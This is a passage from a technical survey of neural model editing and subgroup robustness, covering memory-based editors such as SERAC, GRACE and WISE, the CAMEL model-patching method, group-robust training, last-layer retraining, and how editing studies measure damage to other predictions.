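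That option makes sense under drift, when the old data may never return, but it is no use for editing because it discards all the base model's predictions. The last row is closest to an editing problem, since the base model is right about 90% of the time, and the detector does help there. It still differs from editing because the patch network learns from thousands of labelled examples, whereas an edit request may contain only one.

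Another experiment shows that leaving the original weights untouched does not guarantee locality. Kauschke and Lehmann flipped the MNIST digits partway through a stream and later returned to normal ones. The base model could still classify normal digits, but the detector had since trained only on flipped ones and no longer recognised which inputs the base model could handle. The combined system therefore forgot normal digits as badly as a fine-tuned network. Mixing stored batches of the original data into the detector's training solved the problem but slightly lowered accuracy on the flipped digits.

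### Flipping the labels of stored examples

A correction can also be made in the labelled examples that a nearest-neighbour classifier uses to make predictions. As a baseline for Editable Training, Sinitsin and colleagues used the deep k-nearest-neighbours model that Papernot and McDaniel published in 2018. It compares an image's activations at several layers of a network with those of stored images, and predicts a class from the labels of the k nearest. To make an edit, Sinitsin and colleagues flipped the labels of the nearest neighbours until the model predicted the requested class.

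| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | Test error before editing | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, edited with RMSProp | 6.3% | 1.77% |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 6.36% | 1.76% |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 7.04% | 1.05% |

All the edits succeeded. With 10 neighbours, flipping labels did as much damage as gradient steps, even though it changed no weights, probably because a stored image influences the prediction for every input near it. If all ten neighbours of a frog photograph have the label "frog", an edit to "truck" has to relabel about half of them, and each of those may also be a neighbour of many other frog photographs.

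Using 100 neighbours lowers the drawdown but raises the initial error. If the drawdown consists entirely of added errors, both versions have a test error of about 8.1% after one edit, and the larger neighbourhood has the lower error only from the second edit onward. Editable Training had a smaller drawdown than either version, without a comparable loss of accuracy.

### A nearest-neighbour memory for BERT

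Zhu and colleagues tested a memory with an explicit gate. They adapted kNN-LM, a method by Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) that helps a language model predict the next word by looking up similar contexts in a store. For BERT, each stored key was the model's internal representation of the masked position in a training sentence about a changed fact, and the stored value was the new answer. For a new question, the system finds the nearest key. If the distance is below a threshold ε, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns BERT's own. With 32 changed T-REx facts, the results were:

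| Threshold ε | Changed facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 28.63% |
| 6.5 | 6.25% | 28.50% |
| 7 | 9.38% | 27.33% |
| 8 | 9.38% | 20.29% |
| 10 | 12.50% | 5.91% |
| 12 | 12.50% | 2.29% |

Accuracy on the changed facts never passed 12.50%, or four out of 32. At a threshold of 7, the memory got three changed facts right and lost about 440 correct answers elsewhere. Fine-tuning the first block of the same model under the tightest weight limit got more changed facts right and lost fewer correct answers elsewhere.

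The threshold explains only part of this failure. The results at thresholds of 11 and 12 are identical, which suggests that almost every question receives a stored answer at both settings. But 28 of the 32 answers are wrong, so the nearest key must usually belong to a different fact. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference in wording between the training sentences and the test questions.

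They also describe a more basic problem with facts that share an answer. Suppose an edit changes Charles Darwin's birthplace from the UK to France. BERT learns to predict a masked word by moving its representation of the masked position toward that of the right answer. If it has learned that Darwin and Shakespeare were both born in the UK, its representations of the masked position for the two facts end up close together. The memory then tends to return France as Shakespeare's birthplace too.

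Adjusting the threshold may not help. Suppose the stored key for Darwin is at (5, 0), a reworded question about Darwin is at (4, 1), and a question about Shakespeare is at (4.5, 0.5). The reworded question is about 1.41 from the key and the Shakespeare question is about 0.71 from it, so any threshold wide enough to include the reworded question also includes the Shakespeare question.

Storing the unchanged facts as well would give Shakespeare his own key. But this requires the same search through the training text as retraining does, and the edited entry would still lie among entries that give the old answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that kNN-LM also needs fine-tuning to change facts. Their test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because they tried only one kind of key, which mostly encodes the expected answer. A key that represents the question might separate Darwin from Shakespeare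 better.

### How far a correction should reach

Later evidence partly supports this. Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with a simple cache whose key is the average of the model's final-layer representations over all the words of the input. In the table below, edit success covers both the edited inputs and rewordings of them. The middle row uses the threshold at which the cache had about the same drawdown as MEND.

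| Threshold | Fact-checking: edit success | Fact-checking: loss of accuracy | zsRE questions: edit success | zsRE questions: loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 70% | under 0.1 points | 70% | under 0.1 points |
| Chosen | 96% | under 0.1 points | over 99% | 0.2 points |
| Double | over 99% | 25 points | 100% | 22 points |

At the chosen threshold, the cache roughly matched MEND on both tasks. It did far better than the BERT memory, but the key may not be the only reason. The rewordings were made by translating each question into another language and back, so they were probably closer to the original than a T-REx test question is to a Wikipedia sentence.

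Only a narrow range of thresholds worked. Halving the threshold lost more than a quarter of the successful edits. These must have been rewordings, because an edited input is at distance zero from its own key. Doubling the threshold reduced the model's accuracy by more than a fifth. The right threshold also depended on the task and was 6.5 for fact-checking and 3 for the questions. On a harder set of questions, the cache succeeded in only 32% of cases, compared with 66% for MEND. On Wikipedia passages about ten times as long, the cache failed almost completely.

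The gate's task is even harder when few questions concern an edited fact. If only 10 of 100,000 questions do, and the gate wrongly opens on 0.1% of the rest, it opens about 100 times by mistake and at most 10 times correctly. A useful gate therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms, unless the system can make false alarms harmless.

### Memory-based editors for language models

SERAC, the editor in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), replaces the distance threshold with a trained classifier. It stores each edit as an example and uses two separately trained networks. The scope classifier estimates whether an edit applies to a new input. It learns from pairs of edits and inputs, labelled 1 if the input falls within the edit's scope and 0 otherwise. The counterfactual model learns to give the corrected answer from the edit and the input. Inputs outside the scope of every edit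 go to the base model.

This is much like Kauschke and Lehmann's detector and patch network, but their detector learns where one base model goes wrong, so it needs new labelled errors after each change. The scope classifier learns how edits relate to inputs in general, so after training it can handle a new edit from a single example.

*Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that when SERAC's scope classifier wrongly selects an edit, a much smaller model with different knowledge answers in place of the base model. SERAC also passes on only the most relevant edit, so it cannot combine several. The paper's own method, EREN, instead gives the large model the edits that seem relevant as text. The model can then ignore any that turn out to be irrelevant, so a wrongly selected edit does less harm.

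GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues published in 2023, is closer to the BERT memory. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes each entry as having a key taken from one inner layer, a learned value and its own radius. If a new input's activation falls within the radius of the nearest key, the value takes effect at that layer. Otherwise, the base model runs unchanged. Separate radii let one correction apply to a wider range of activations than another. They do not solve the Darwin example, where the unrelated question is nearer than the reworded one, unless the chosen layer represents the questions differently. The radius can also start out very wide, as in the medical study, which sets it to 1.0 in cosine distance. By the usual definition, that includes every activation at less than a right angle to the key.

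WISE, from 2024, writes its edits into a copy of one weight matrix. According to *HoReN* (2026), it measures how strongly each word piece activates the difference between the copy and the original, and uses the copy only above a learned threshold. The copy starts identical to the original, so using it by mistake may do little harm while there are few edits. As edits accumulate, they can interfere with one another inside the copy. According to *LOKI* (2026), WISE therefore spreads them over different subsets of the copy's weights and later merges them.

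Later editors mostly refine how corrections are stored and the gate that decides when to apply them. REPAIR extends WISE with several edited copies and compares each copy's activation score with that of the original block. MEMOIR (2025) tries to minimise overwriting as edits accumulate. MELO and ELDER store corrections in LoRA add-ons. *LadderEdit* (2026) treats the gates of GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR as part of the editors and tests each editor with its own gate, so differences in the results may partly reflect the gates.

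Citations connect only some of this work. SERAC's training follows KnowledgeEditor and MEND, both cited in its paper, and Mitchell and colleagues in turn cite both Sinitsin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues. This links SERAC to the early studies at least indirectly, through learned editors. GRACE strongly resembles the BERT memory, and WISE has something in common with a patch network, but these similarities are not evidence of borrowing. Nearest-neighbour lookup was familiar long before anyone used it for editing. The early groups did not all build on one another either, as Zhu and colleagues cite neither Kauschke and Lehmann nor Sinitsin and colleagues.

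Paraphrases remain a weakness of these memories. *PRISM Edit* (2026) finds that its own method, which changes weights, consistently outperforms GRACE and WISE on measures that include paraphrases. It attributes the difference to the memories' dependence on how well a new input matches a stored entry.

Editors that change weights have a version of the same problem. Guo and colleagues found that in diffusion language models, differently worded questions about one fact produce internal representations spread over a region. An edit based on one sentence covers only a point in that region. Their editor therefore fits each correction to many partly masked versions of the sentence, including some that hide the subject and show the new answer. On LLaDA-8B, accuracy on questions that ask for the subject given the answer rose from 22.4% to 63.2%, and unrelated questions activated the edit no more than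 before.

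## Correcting a classifier that fails on a subgroup

Goel and colleagues' model patching corrects a classifier's failure on a whole subgroup instead of a single prediction. In their skin training images, coloured bandages appear on 7,420 of the 15,482 harmless lesions and on none of the 1,843 malignant ones. No training image therefore contradicts the rule that a bandage means "harmless", and the collection has no bandaged melanoma to use as an edit request.

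The bandage is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is right. Other researchers had removed markings from skin images with Photoshop or image-processing tools before retraining. That works only if someone can describe the difference between the subgroups well enough to erase it. Model patching instead learns the difference from the images. Goel and colleagues' implementation, CAMEL, builds on group-robust training, an earlier method.

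### Group-robust training

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study such failures by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images, but on only half of the test images, where each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

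Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average. Group-robust training instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g} [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here g indexes the groups, P_g is the data in group g, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight. The corresponding metric is robust accuracy, the accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup.

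The new objective alone did little for large networks. Such a network can memorise every training image, including the 56 rare ones. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and so is the maximum, which leaves nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that group-robust training needs strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly. They tried heavily penalising large weights and stopping training early. In their second image dataset, CelebA, the network has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

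| Robust accuracy on test images | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group-robust | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Large weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation makes ordinary training worse for the rare groups. When a network cannot fit every training image, it fits the images from these groups poorly because they contribute least to the average loss.

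Small groups also show a larger drop in accuracy between training and test images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant to tune. With the large weight penalty, this adjustment raised robust accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, group-robust training reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for sampling every group equally often.

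### Generating an image's counterpart

Group-robust training changes how much each existing image counts. CAMEL's first stage instead generates new images by translating an image from one subgroup of a class into another, for example by adding a bandage to a photo of a harmless lesion.

The method uses a CycleGAN, which has two image-generating networks. One turns images of subgroup A into images of subgroup B, and the other does the reverse. Two more networks, the discriminators, are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators to produce realistic images. A generator could still produce a realistic image of subgroup B that is unrelated to the original, so a cycle-consistency loss penalizes pixel differences between the original and the image obtained by translating it to B and back. An identity loss discourages a generator from changing an image that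 is already in its target subgroup. Training doesn't require photographs of the same lesion with and without a bandage.

Both subgroups belong to the same class, so the generator should learn to change the bandage and leave the signs of a harmless lesion alone. But the generators had little training data. Goel and colleagues used 100 images from each subgroup of harmless lesions, and as few as 56 per subgroup in Waterbirds. Training was unstable on CelebA, so they chose the best version by looking at samples.

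In the skin images, no malignant lesions are bandaged, so CAMEL translates only images of harmless lesions. The classifier never sees a bandaged melanoma, but it can learn from the harmless pairs that a bandage should not change its prediction. This has to carry over to malignant lesions.

### The loss for retraining

The second stage trains the classifier on the original and generated images. One part of its loss adapts group-robust training to classes that contain subgroups:

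L_SGDRO(θ) = E_y [ max_{z∈Z_y} E_{(x,y)∼P_z} ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

Z_y is the set of subgroups of class y. CAMEL's loss takes the highest subgroup loss in each class and averages these over the classes. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on harmless lesions with a bandage, 0.2 on harmless lesions without one, and 0.6 on malignant lesions. The group-robust loss is 0.6 and depends only on the malignant images. If both classes count equally, CAMEL's loss is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.4, so both classes contribute to the gradient.

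The other part is a consistency penalty. For an image x in a class with k subgroups, let x̃_z be its generated version in subgroup z, and let m̃ be the average of the classifier's predictions on all k versions. The penalty has two terms:

L_s = (1/k) Σ_z KL( f_θ(x̃_z) ‖ m̃ )

L_t = KL( f_θ(x) ‖ m̃ )

L_c = ½ E[L_s + L_t]

The self-consistency loss L_s is zero when the classifier gives the same probabilities to every generated version. The translation loss L_t keeps the prediction on the real image close to the average prediction on the generated versions, so that the classifier learns to ignore flaws the CycleGAN may have introduced. The full objective is L_SGDRO + λL_c, where λ sets the strength of the penalty L_c.

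Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities (0.9, 0.1) to the version with a bandage and (0.5, 0.5) to the version without. Their average is (0.7, 0.3). The KL divergence from this average is 0.116 for the bandaged version and 0.087 for the other, so L_s is about 0.102 nats (natural-log units). If the real image also gets (0.9, 0.1), L_t is 0.116 and the penalty is about 0.109. In the main Waterbirds experiment λ was 100, which would make the weighted penalty 10.9, compared with a cross-entropy of only 0.105 for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Training at this setting therefore strongly favors similar predictions for the different versions.

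This penalty compares the new classifier's predictions only with one another, unlike the KL term in Editable Training. A classifier that gave every image the same probabilities would have no penalty, so the method also needs the classification loss.

### Coupled sets and the bound

Goel and colleagues justify the penalty with the idealised assumption that every image belongs to a coupled set, which contains one image from each subgroup of its class. The images in a coupled set share everything that matters to the class and differ only in the features of their subgroup, like the same lesion photographed with and without a bandage. Most of an image's counterparts are not in the dataset, so the CycleGAN generates substitutes.

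The goal is to make the prediction independent of the subgroup within each coupled set. Mutual information measures how much two variables depend on each other, and it is zero when they are independent. For true coupled sets, the mutual information between prediction and subgroup equals the self-consistency loss, averaged over the sets. This goal is stricter than making predictions independent of the subgroup across a whole class, where differences between individual images could cancel out.

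The proof has to allow for flaws in the generated images, because they are only substitutes for real ones. The square root of the self-consistency loss for two predictions behaves like a distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. The distance between the predictions on two real counterparts is therefore at most the sum of three distances: from the first real image to its generated version, from that version to the generated version of the second image, and from there to the second real image. The CycleGAN's loss bounds the first and last distances, and the consistency penalty measures the middle one. For classes with two subgroups, squaring the sum and averaging over the data gives an upper bound on the mutual information.

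The bound doesn't quite cover the system used in the experiments. The proof uses a discriminator that receives each real image together with its generated version, but the experiments used the original CycleGAN, which compares pixels. The bound explains why the penalty is sensible but does not guarantee that a particular trained classifier is unaffected by bandages.

Goel and colleagues also measured directly how much information a classifier's features carry about a marking on handwritten digits. They trained classifiers to tell even digits from odd on a set in which 99% of even digits were clean and 99% of odd digits had a zigzag drawn over them. They then trained a small extra predictor to guess from the classifier's features whether a digit had a zigzag. The estimated mutual information between the features and the zigzag was 0.67 nats for ordinary training, close to the maximum of 0.69.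 It was 0.33 for group-robust training and 0.02 for CAMEL.

### Results on three image collections

The table gives robust accuracy, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.71% | 83.81% | 89.12% |
| CelebA, with most non-blond women removed | 62.22% | 82.20% | 83.90% |
| Skin images | 65.59% | 64.97% | 77.45% |

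These figures are a better guide than the paper's headline gains. The abstract's "up to 33%" is a relative reduction in error on Waterbirds, from 16.19% to 10.88%, which raises accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. For the skin images, the paper reports a gain of 11.7% over group-robust training, but the difference in its table is 12.5 points.

The Waterbirds result is the clearest. On CelebA, CAMEL leads group-robust training by 1.7 points. That is about three photographs, since the test set has only 180 blond men, and it is less than the variation between runs of group-robust training. The group-robust figure for Waterbirds is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Goel and colleagues kept the whole background in view, whereas the original preparation crops out some of it, which makes the task easier.

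On the skin images, CAMEL raised accuracy on malignant lesions from 65.59% to 78.86%, or about 32 more of the 239 in the test set. This is the most important result in the table, but the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a harmless one, stayed at about 92.5%. The classifier did not get better overall at ranking lesions by risk, and a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant might have achieved part of the gain. Goel and colleagues also used an adjustment for small groups in CAMEL but not in the group-robust baseline. The malignant class is the smallest group, so the baseline may be weaker than it had to be.

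The test set has no bandaged melanomas either, so the 77.45% does not directly measure performance on the most dangerous case. Goel and colleagues pasted bandages onto malignant images and show a heat map in which CAMEL's attention moves from the bandage to the lesion, but they give no accuracy for these images.

### How much the generated images contribute

Generated images did not help much by themselves. When Goel and colleagues added the CycleGAN's images to ordinary training on Waterbirds, robust accuracy rose from 72.71% to 76.88%, far short of the 89.12% with the full objective. They also varied the strength of the penalty and replaced the generated images with other kinds:

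| Images compared by the penalty, Waterbirds | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images from different subgroups | 74.22% | 71.88% | 74.22% |
| Heuristic augmentation | 87.50% | 88.54% | 79.17% |
| CycleGAN images (CAMEL) | 82.03% | 83.33% | 89.06% |
| CycleGAN images and heuristic augmentation | 89.06% | 90.62% | 53.45% |

Heuristic augmentation applies standard changes such as rotation, flipping, colour shifts and cutting out patches. It does not target the background, yet its best result is only half a point below CAMEL's, so most of the gain in robust accuracy does not seem to depend on learning what separates the subgroups. CAMEL has a clearer advantage in the largest gap between subgroups of a class, which was 3.13 points with CAMEL and 6.48 with heuristic augmentation.

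The kind of image affects how strong the penalty can be. At λ = 200, CAMEL gave its best result, but heuristic augmentation got much worse. This fits the theory, since a colour shift can remove information about the species, and a strong penalty then forces the classifier to ignore that information. Combining both kinds of image gave the best result at λ = 50 but nearly the worst possible at λ = 200, so anyone combining them has to tune λ carefully.

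Pairing real images from different subgroups did badly at every setting. Two photographs of different birds differ in much more than the background, and the penalty trains the classifier to ignore all of these differences.

### Changes that a locality test would count as damage

Model patching does not try to preserve the base model's predictions. The accuracies for each subgroup of Waterbirds show how many of them change:

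| Test subgroup | Images | Ordinary training | CAMEL | Net change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,255 | 98.92% | 90.84% | −182 |
| Landbirds on water | 2,255 | 75.12% | 90.40% | +345 |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 72.71% | 89.69% | +109 |
| Waterbirds on water | 642 | 94.95% | 89.58% | −34 |

At least 670 of the 5,794 predictions changed, or about 12%, and at least 216 of those went from right to wrong. That would be a serious failure for a correction to a single example, but here it follows from the aim of making the classifier ignore the background, which had helped the ordinary network classify landbirds on land correctly.

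Whether better accuracy on rare subgroups is worth a loss of overall accuracy depends on the photographs the classifier will be used on. If they had the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, overall accuracy would fall from about 97% to about 91%. Accepting that drop means deciding that errors on rare subgroups matter more than other errors, which is easy to defend for melanomas.

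The method also needs a subgroup label for every training image, so someone has to notice the spurious feature and then mark which images contain it. It trains one or more CycleGANs for each class it translates, then retrains the classifier.

### Balancing the data

Later work found that much simpler methods do about as well on the standard benchmarks. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded images until every group was the size of the smallest one. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. Robust accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for their own run of group-robust training. On CelebA, balancing reached 85.6%, below the 86.9% for group-robust training. Training on the balanced data was about seven times faster.

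Balancing did worse than group-robust training on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the model must predict whether one sentence contradicts the other. Robust accuracy was 68.9% with balancing and 78.0% with group-robust training. The spurious feature is a negation such as "never", which is common in contradictions. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that too few sentences contain negations to justify discarding as much data as balancing does.

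Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings and chose the one with the best robust accuracy on a validation set. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7%. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points over four datasets. Group labels thus mattered more for choosing among trained networks than for training them. Goel and colleagues saw the same effect in their skin experiments, where choosing by the area under the ROC curve lowered CAMEL's robust accuracy from 77.45% to 66.67%.

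### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that relies on the background to classify birds has failed to learn what the birds look like. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its robust accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background. The network had learned enough to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background in ordinary images.

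Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a correction method that requires little computation. It keeps all the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Only this set needs group labels.

| Method | Reported by | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 47.8% |
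| Ordinary training, tuned for robust accuracy | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Group-robust training | Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Equal groups by discarding images | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| New last layer (DFR) | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9% | 88.3% |

CAMEL's figures do not belong in this table because Goel and colleagues changed both datasets. Still, these benchmarks give little evidence that correcting a subgroup failure requires an image generator. Last-layer retraining is also much closer to an edit than CAMEL is, since it starts from a trained network and changes a small part of it in minutes.

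The skin images are a harder test. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to a similar selection and filled the missing subgroup by pasting coloured patches onto malignant images:

| Subgroup | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
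| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |

With the new layer, the classifier detected about 103 more of the 479 malignant lesions without a patch, but it also called about 275 more of the 1,658 harmless ones without a patch malignant. As with CAMEL, some of the extra detections may come from a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant.

The last row is odd because the ordinary network did no worse on malignant lesions with a patch than without one, although the patch should have misled it. The new layer did far better on those with a patch. The retraining set contained pasted patches only on malignant images, and these may look different from real patches, so the new layer could have learned to recognise the pasting. If so, the 98.61% does not show that the network would correctly classify a real bandaged melanoma.

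Le and colleagues also looked at individual units in the last layer of features. Some responded only to lesions and others only to patches, so retraining the last layer can keep the lesion units and drop the patch units. But some units responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can only reweight these units, so it cannot keep the useful response without the harmful one. Correcting them would mean changing earlier layers.

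### Group robustness in 2025 and 2026

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun criticized the benchmarks in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024). They compared 22 methods, and the best one on Waterbirds, DFR, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious feature, they compared how well a group-balanced model and an ordinary one explain the worst group. The balanced model did much better on Waterbirds but slightly worse on NICO++. A method designed to remove a spurious feature helps little where that feature is not the main problem. Reweighting, resampling and group-robust training were among the few methods that did consistently well across benchmarks.

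Researchers still use the same datasets. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and the skin images, among others. *SAGE* (2026), which like CAMEL generates images for rare subgroups, still uses group-robust training and DFR as baselines. Several newer methods share DFR's premise that the features are mostly sound. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer with several classifiers that rely on different features. *HSFM* (2026) freezes everything except the prediction layer.

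The main open problem is the need for group labels. Many methods can now train without them, but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) observes that all the methods it compares still use group information to select the final model. In the comparison in *SAGE*, JTT, which trains without group labels, has a robust accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA when group labels are available for validation and 40.6% when they are not.

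A few labelled examples may not be enough either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested corrections with only two validation images for each minority group and concluded that this makes model selection unreliable. On an artificial dataset of squares, average accuracy over the groups was 51.1% before correction, 52.1% with DFR and 61.3% with group-robust training. CFKD, which does not use group labels, reached 94.5%. The simple remedies look much weaker when there are very few examples of the subgroup, which is likely for a newly discovered failure.

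Mislabelled images are another difficulty, since a method that concentrates on the worst group can end up concentrating on them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images, and tests methods with up to 60% of minority-subgroup labels corrupted.

### Subgroup failures as a target for editing

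*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) later combined the aim of model patching with the means of model editing. It estimates how each component of a trained network contributes to its predictions, then switches off those that hurt the worst subgroup. On CelebA, switching off 26 of 22,720 components raised robust accuracy from 47% to 85%. Finding those components required 20 training examples from each subgroup and no retraining. Overall test accuracy fell by 5%, a larger drop than most single-example edits cause, but the correction covers a whole subgroup.

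*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) searches for a single weight to change. It minimises the same worst-group loss as group-robust training, subject to a limit on how many weights may differ from the base model's. The chosen weight can change by any amount, whereas Zhu and colleagues limited how far each weight could move.

Both of these edit classifiers. There does not appear to be a language-model editor designed to raise accuracy on the worst subgroup. KnowledgeEditor, MEND, SERAC and ROME all start from a requested output for a particular input. Zhu and colleagues named learned biases as a reason to modify a text model, but their experiments replaced individual facts. Subgroup failures can be reduced in text models. Sagawa and colleagues raised BERT's robust accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.4% to 77.7% by fine-tuning it with the group-robust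 objective, using 206,175 labelled examples. An editor's usual request provides only the right answer for one input, without identifying which feature misled the model or which other inputs share it.

Larger models still fail in this way. *SpurLens* (2025) tested whether multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could tell if Waterbirds pictures contained a waterbird. None of the models had trained on the dataset's artificial link between birds and backgrounds, but every model's accuracy varied significantly with the background. The paper acknowledges that some of the errors may occur because the pasted birds look unnatural.

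## Measuring damage to other predictions

An edit can change the prediction on an unrelated input from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. Editing studies count these changes differently, so the same edit can look harmless by one paper's measure and damaging by another's.

### Changed predictions and lost accuracy

Sinitsin and colleagues define locality by the share of control inputs whose predicted class changes, whether from right to wrong, wrong to right, or one wrong class to another. But they report drawdown, the difference between the error rates before and after an edit. If an edit breaks 100 of 10,000 test predictions and repairs 100 others, the drawdown is zero even though 2% of the predictions have changed.

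Drawdown therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of changed predictions. With Editable Training on CIFAR-10, the network had a test error of 6.31% and a drawdown of 0.86%, so an average edit changed at least 86 of the 10,000 predictions. It could have changed about 1,350, by repairing all 631 existing errors and breaking 717 other predictions. The range is wider for less accurate classifiers. On ImageNet, where the prepared ResNet-18 got 30.61% of images wrong, a drawdown of 0.57% could mean that anywhere from 0.57% to about 62% of predictions changed. The true figures are probably near the bottom of these ranges, since edits don't tend to repair unrelated mistakes, but drawdown alone is not enough to confirm this.

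The choice of measure is a little odd, because the training objective in Editable Training penalises any change to the base model's predictions, whether those predictions were right or wrong. That objective matches the definition of locality better than the evaluation does.

### What an average of two accuracies hides

Zhu and colleagues score an editor by averaging its accuracy on the changed facts and its accuracy on the unchanged ones. BERT-Base, fine-tuned on T-REx but not yet edited, answers 50.50% of the questions correctly. It should get almost none of the changed facts right, since they contradict what it learned, so its average should be about 25%. Fine-tuning its last block without a weight limit gives 82.50% on 32 changed facts and 1.12% on the unchanged ones, an average of 41.8%. The score therefore ranks a model that gets almost all the unchanged facts wrong above the unedited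 model. A harmonic mean, which is low when either accuracy is low, would give the fine-tuned model 2.2%.

In the average, getting one more of the 32 changed facts right also counts as much as getting about 1,060 of the others right. Zhu and colleagues chose the weight limit to maximise the average, so this ratio influenced the edited models themselves.

Even the separate accuracy on unchanged facts misses some changes, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves it as it was.

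### Four separate measures

De Cao and colleagues report four measures instead of one:

- Success rate is the share of edited inputs that receive the requested output.
- Retain accuracy is the share of other inputs on which the edited model repeats the base model's prediction.
- Equivalence accuracy is the share of paraphrases that receive the new output.
- Performance deterioration is 1 minus the ratio of the edited model's test accuracy to the base model's.

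Measured on the same control set, retain accuracy is 1 minus the quantity that Sinitsin and colleagues proposed to minimise. Performance deterioration resembles drawdown but is relative to the original accuracy, so a fall in accuracy from 50% to 48% is a drawdown of two percentage points and a deterioration of 4%.

Their results for ordinary fine-tuning show how much the measures can differ. The fact-checking model is a BERT that labels claims true or false, and the question-answering model is a BART, a Transformer that writes out its answer. The weight limit comes from Zhu and colleagues.

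| Task | Weights tuned | Success | Retain accuracy | Equivalence accuracy | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | First layer | 100% | 99.44% | 42.24% | 0.00% |
| Fact-checking | All | 100% | 86.95% | 95.58% | 2.25% |
| Fact-checking | All, with weight limit | 100% | 94.07% | 83.30% | 0.10% |
| Questions | First layer | 98.68% | 91.43% | 89.86% | 0.41% |
| Questions | All | 100% | 67.55% | 97.77% | 4.50% |

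In the last row, the average edit changed almost a third of the model's other answers, while accuracy fell by only 4.5%. In the third row, about 6% of fact-checking predictions changed, but accuracy hardly moved. Fact-checking has only two labels, so every changed prediction either breaks a right answer or repairs a wrong one. The breakages and repairs must therefore have nearly cancelled out, at roughly 3% each.

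The first row shows why paraphrases need their own measure. The edits always succeeded and disturbed almost nothing else, but they failed on more than half of the paraphrases.

De Cao and colleagues produced the paraphrases by translating each input into another language and back. For the questions they also had paraphrases written by people, and equivalence accuracy was higher on those, for example 93.59% instead of 89.86% when they tuned the first layer. They suspect that some of the automatic paraphrases are not fluent or do not keep the original meaning. If so, accuracy measured on the automatic paraphrases somewhat understates generalisation.

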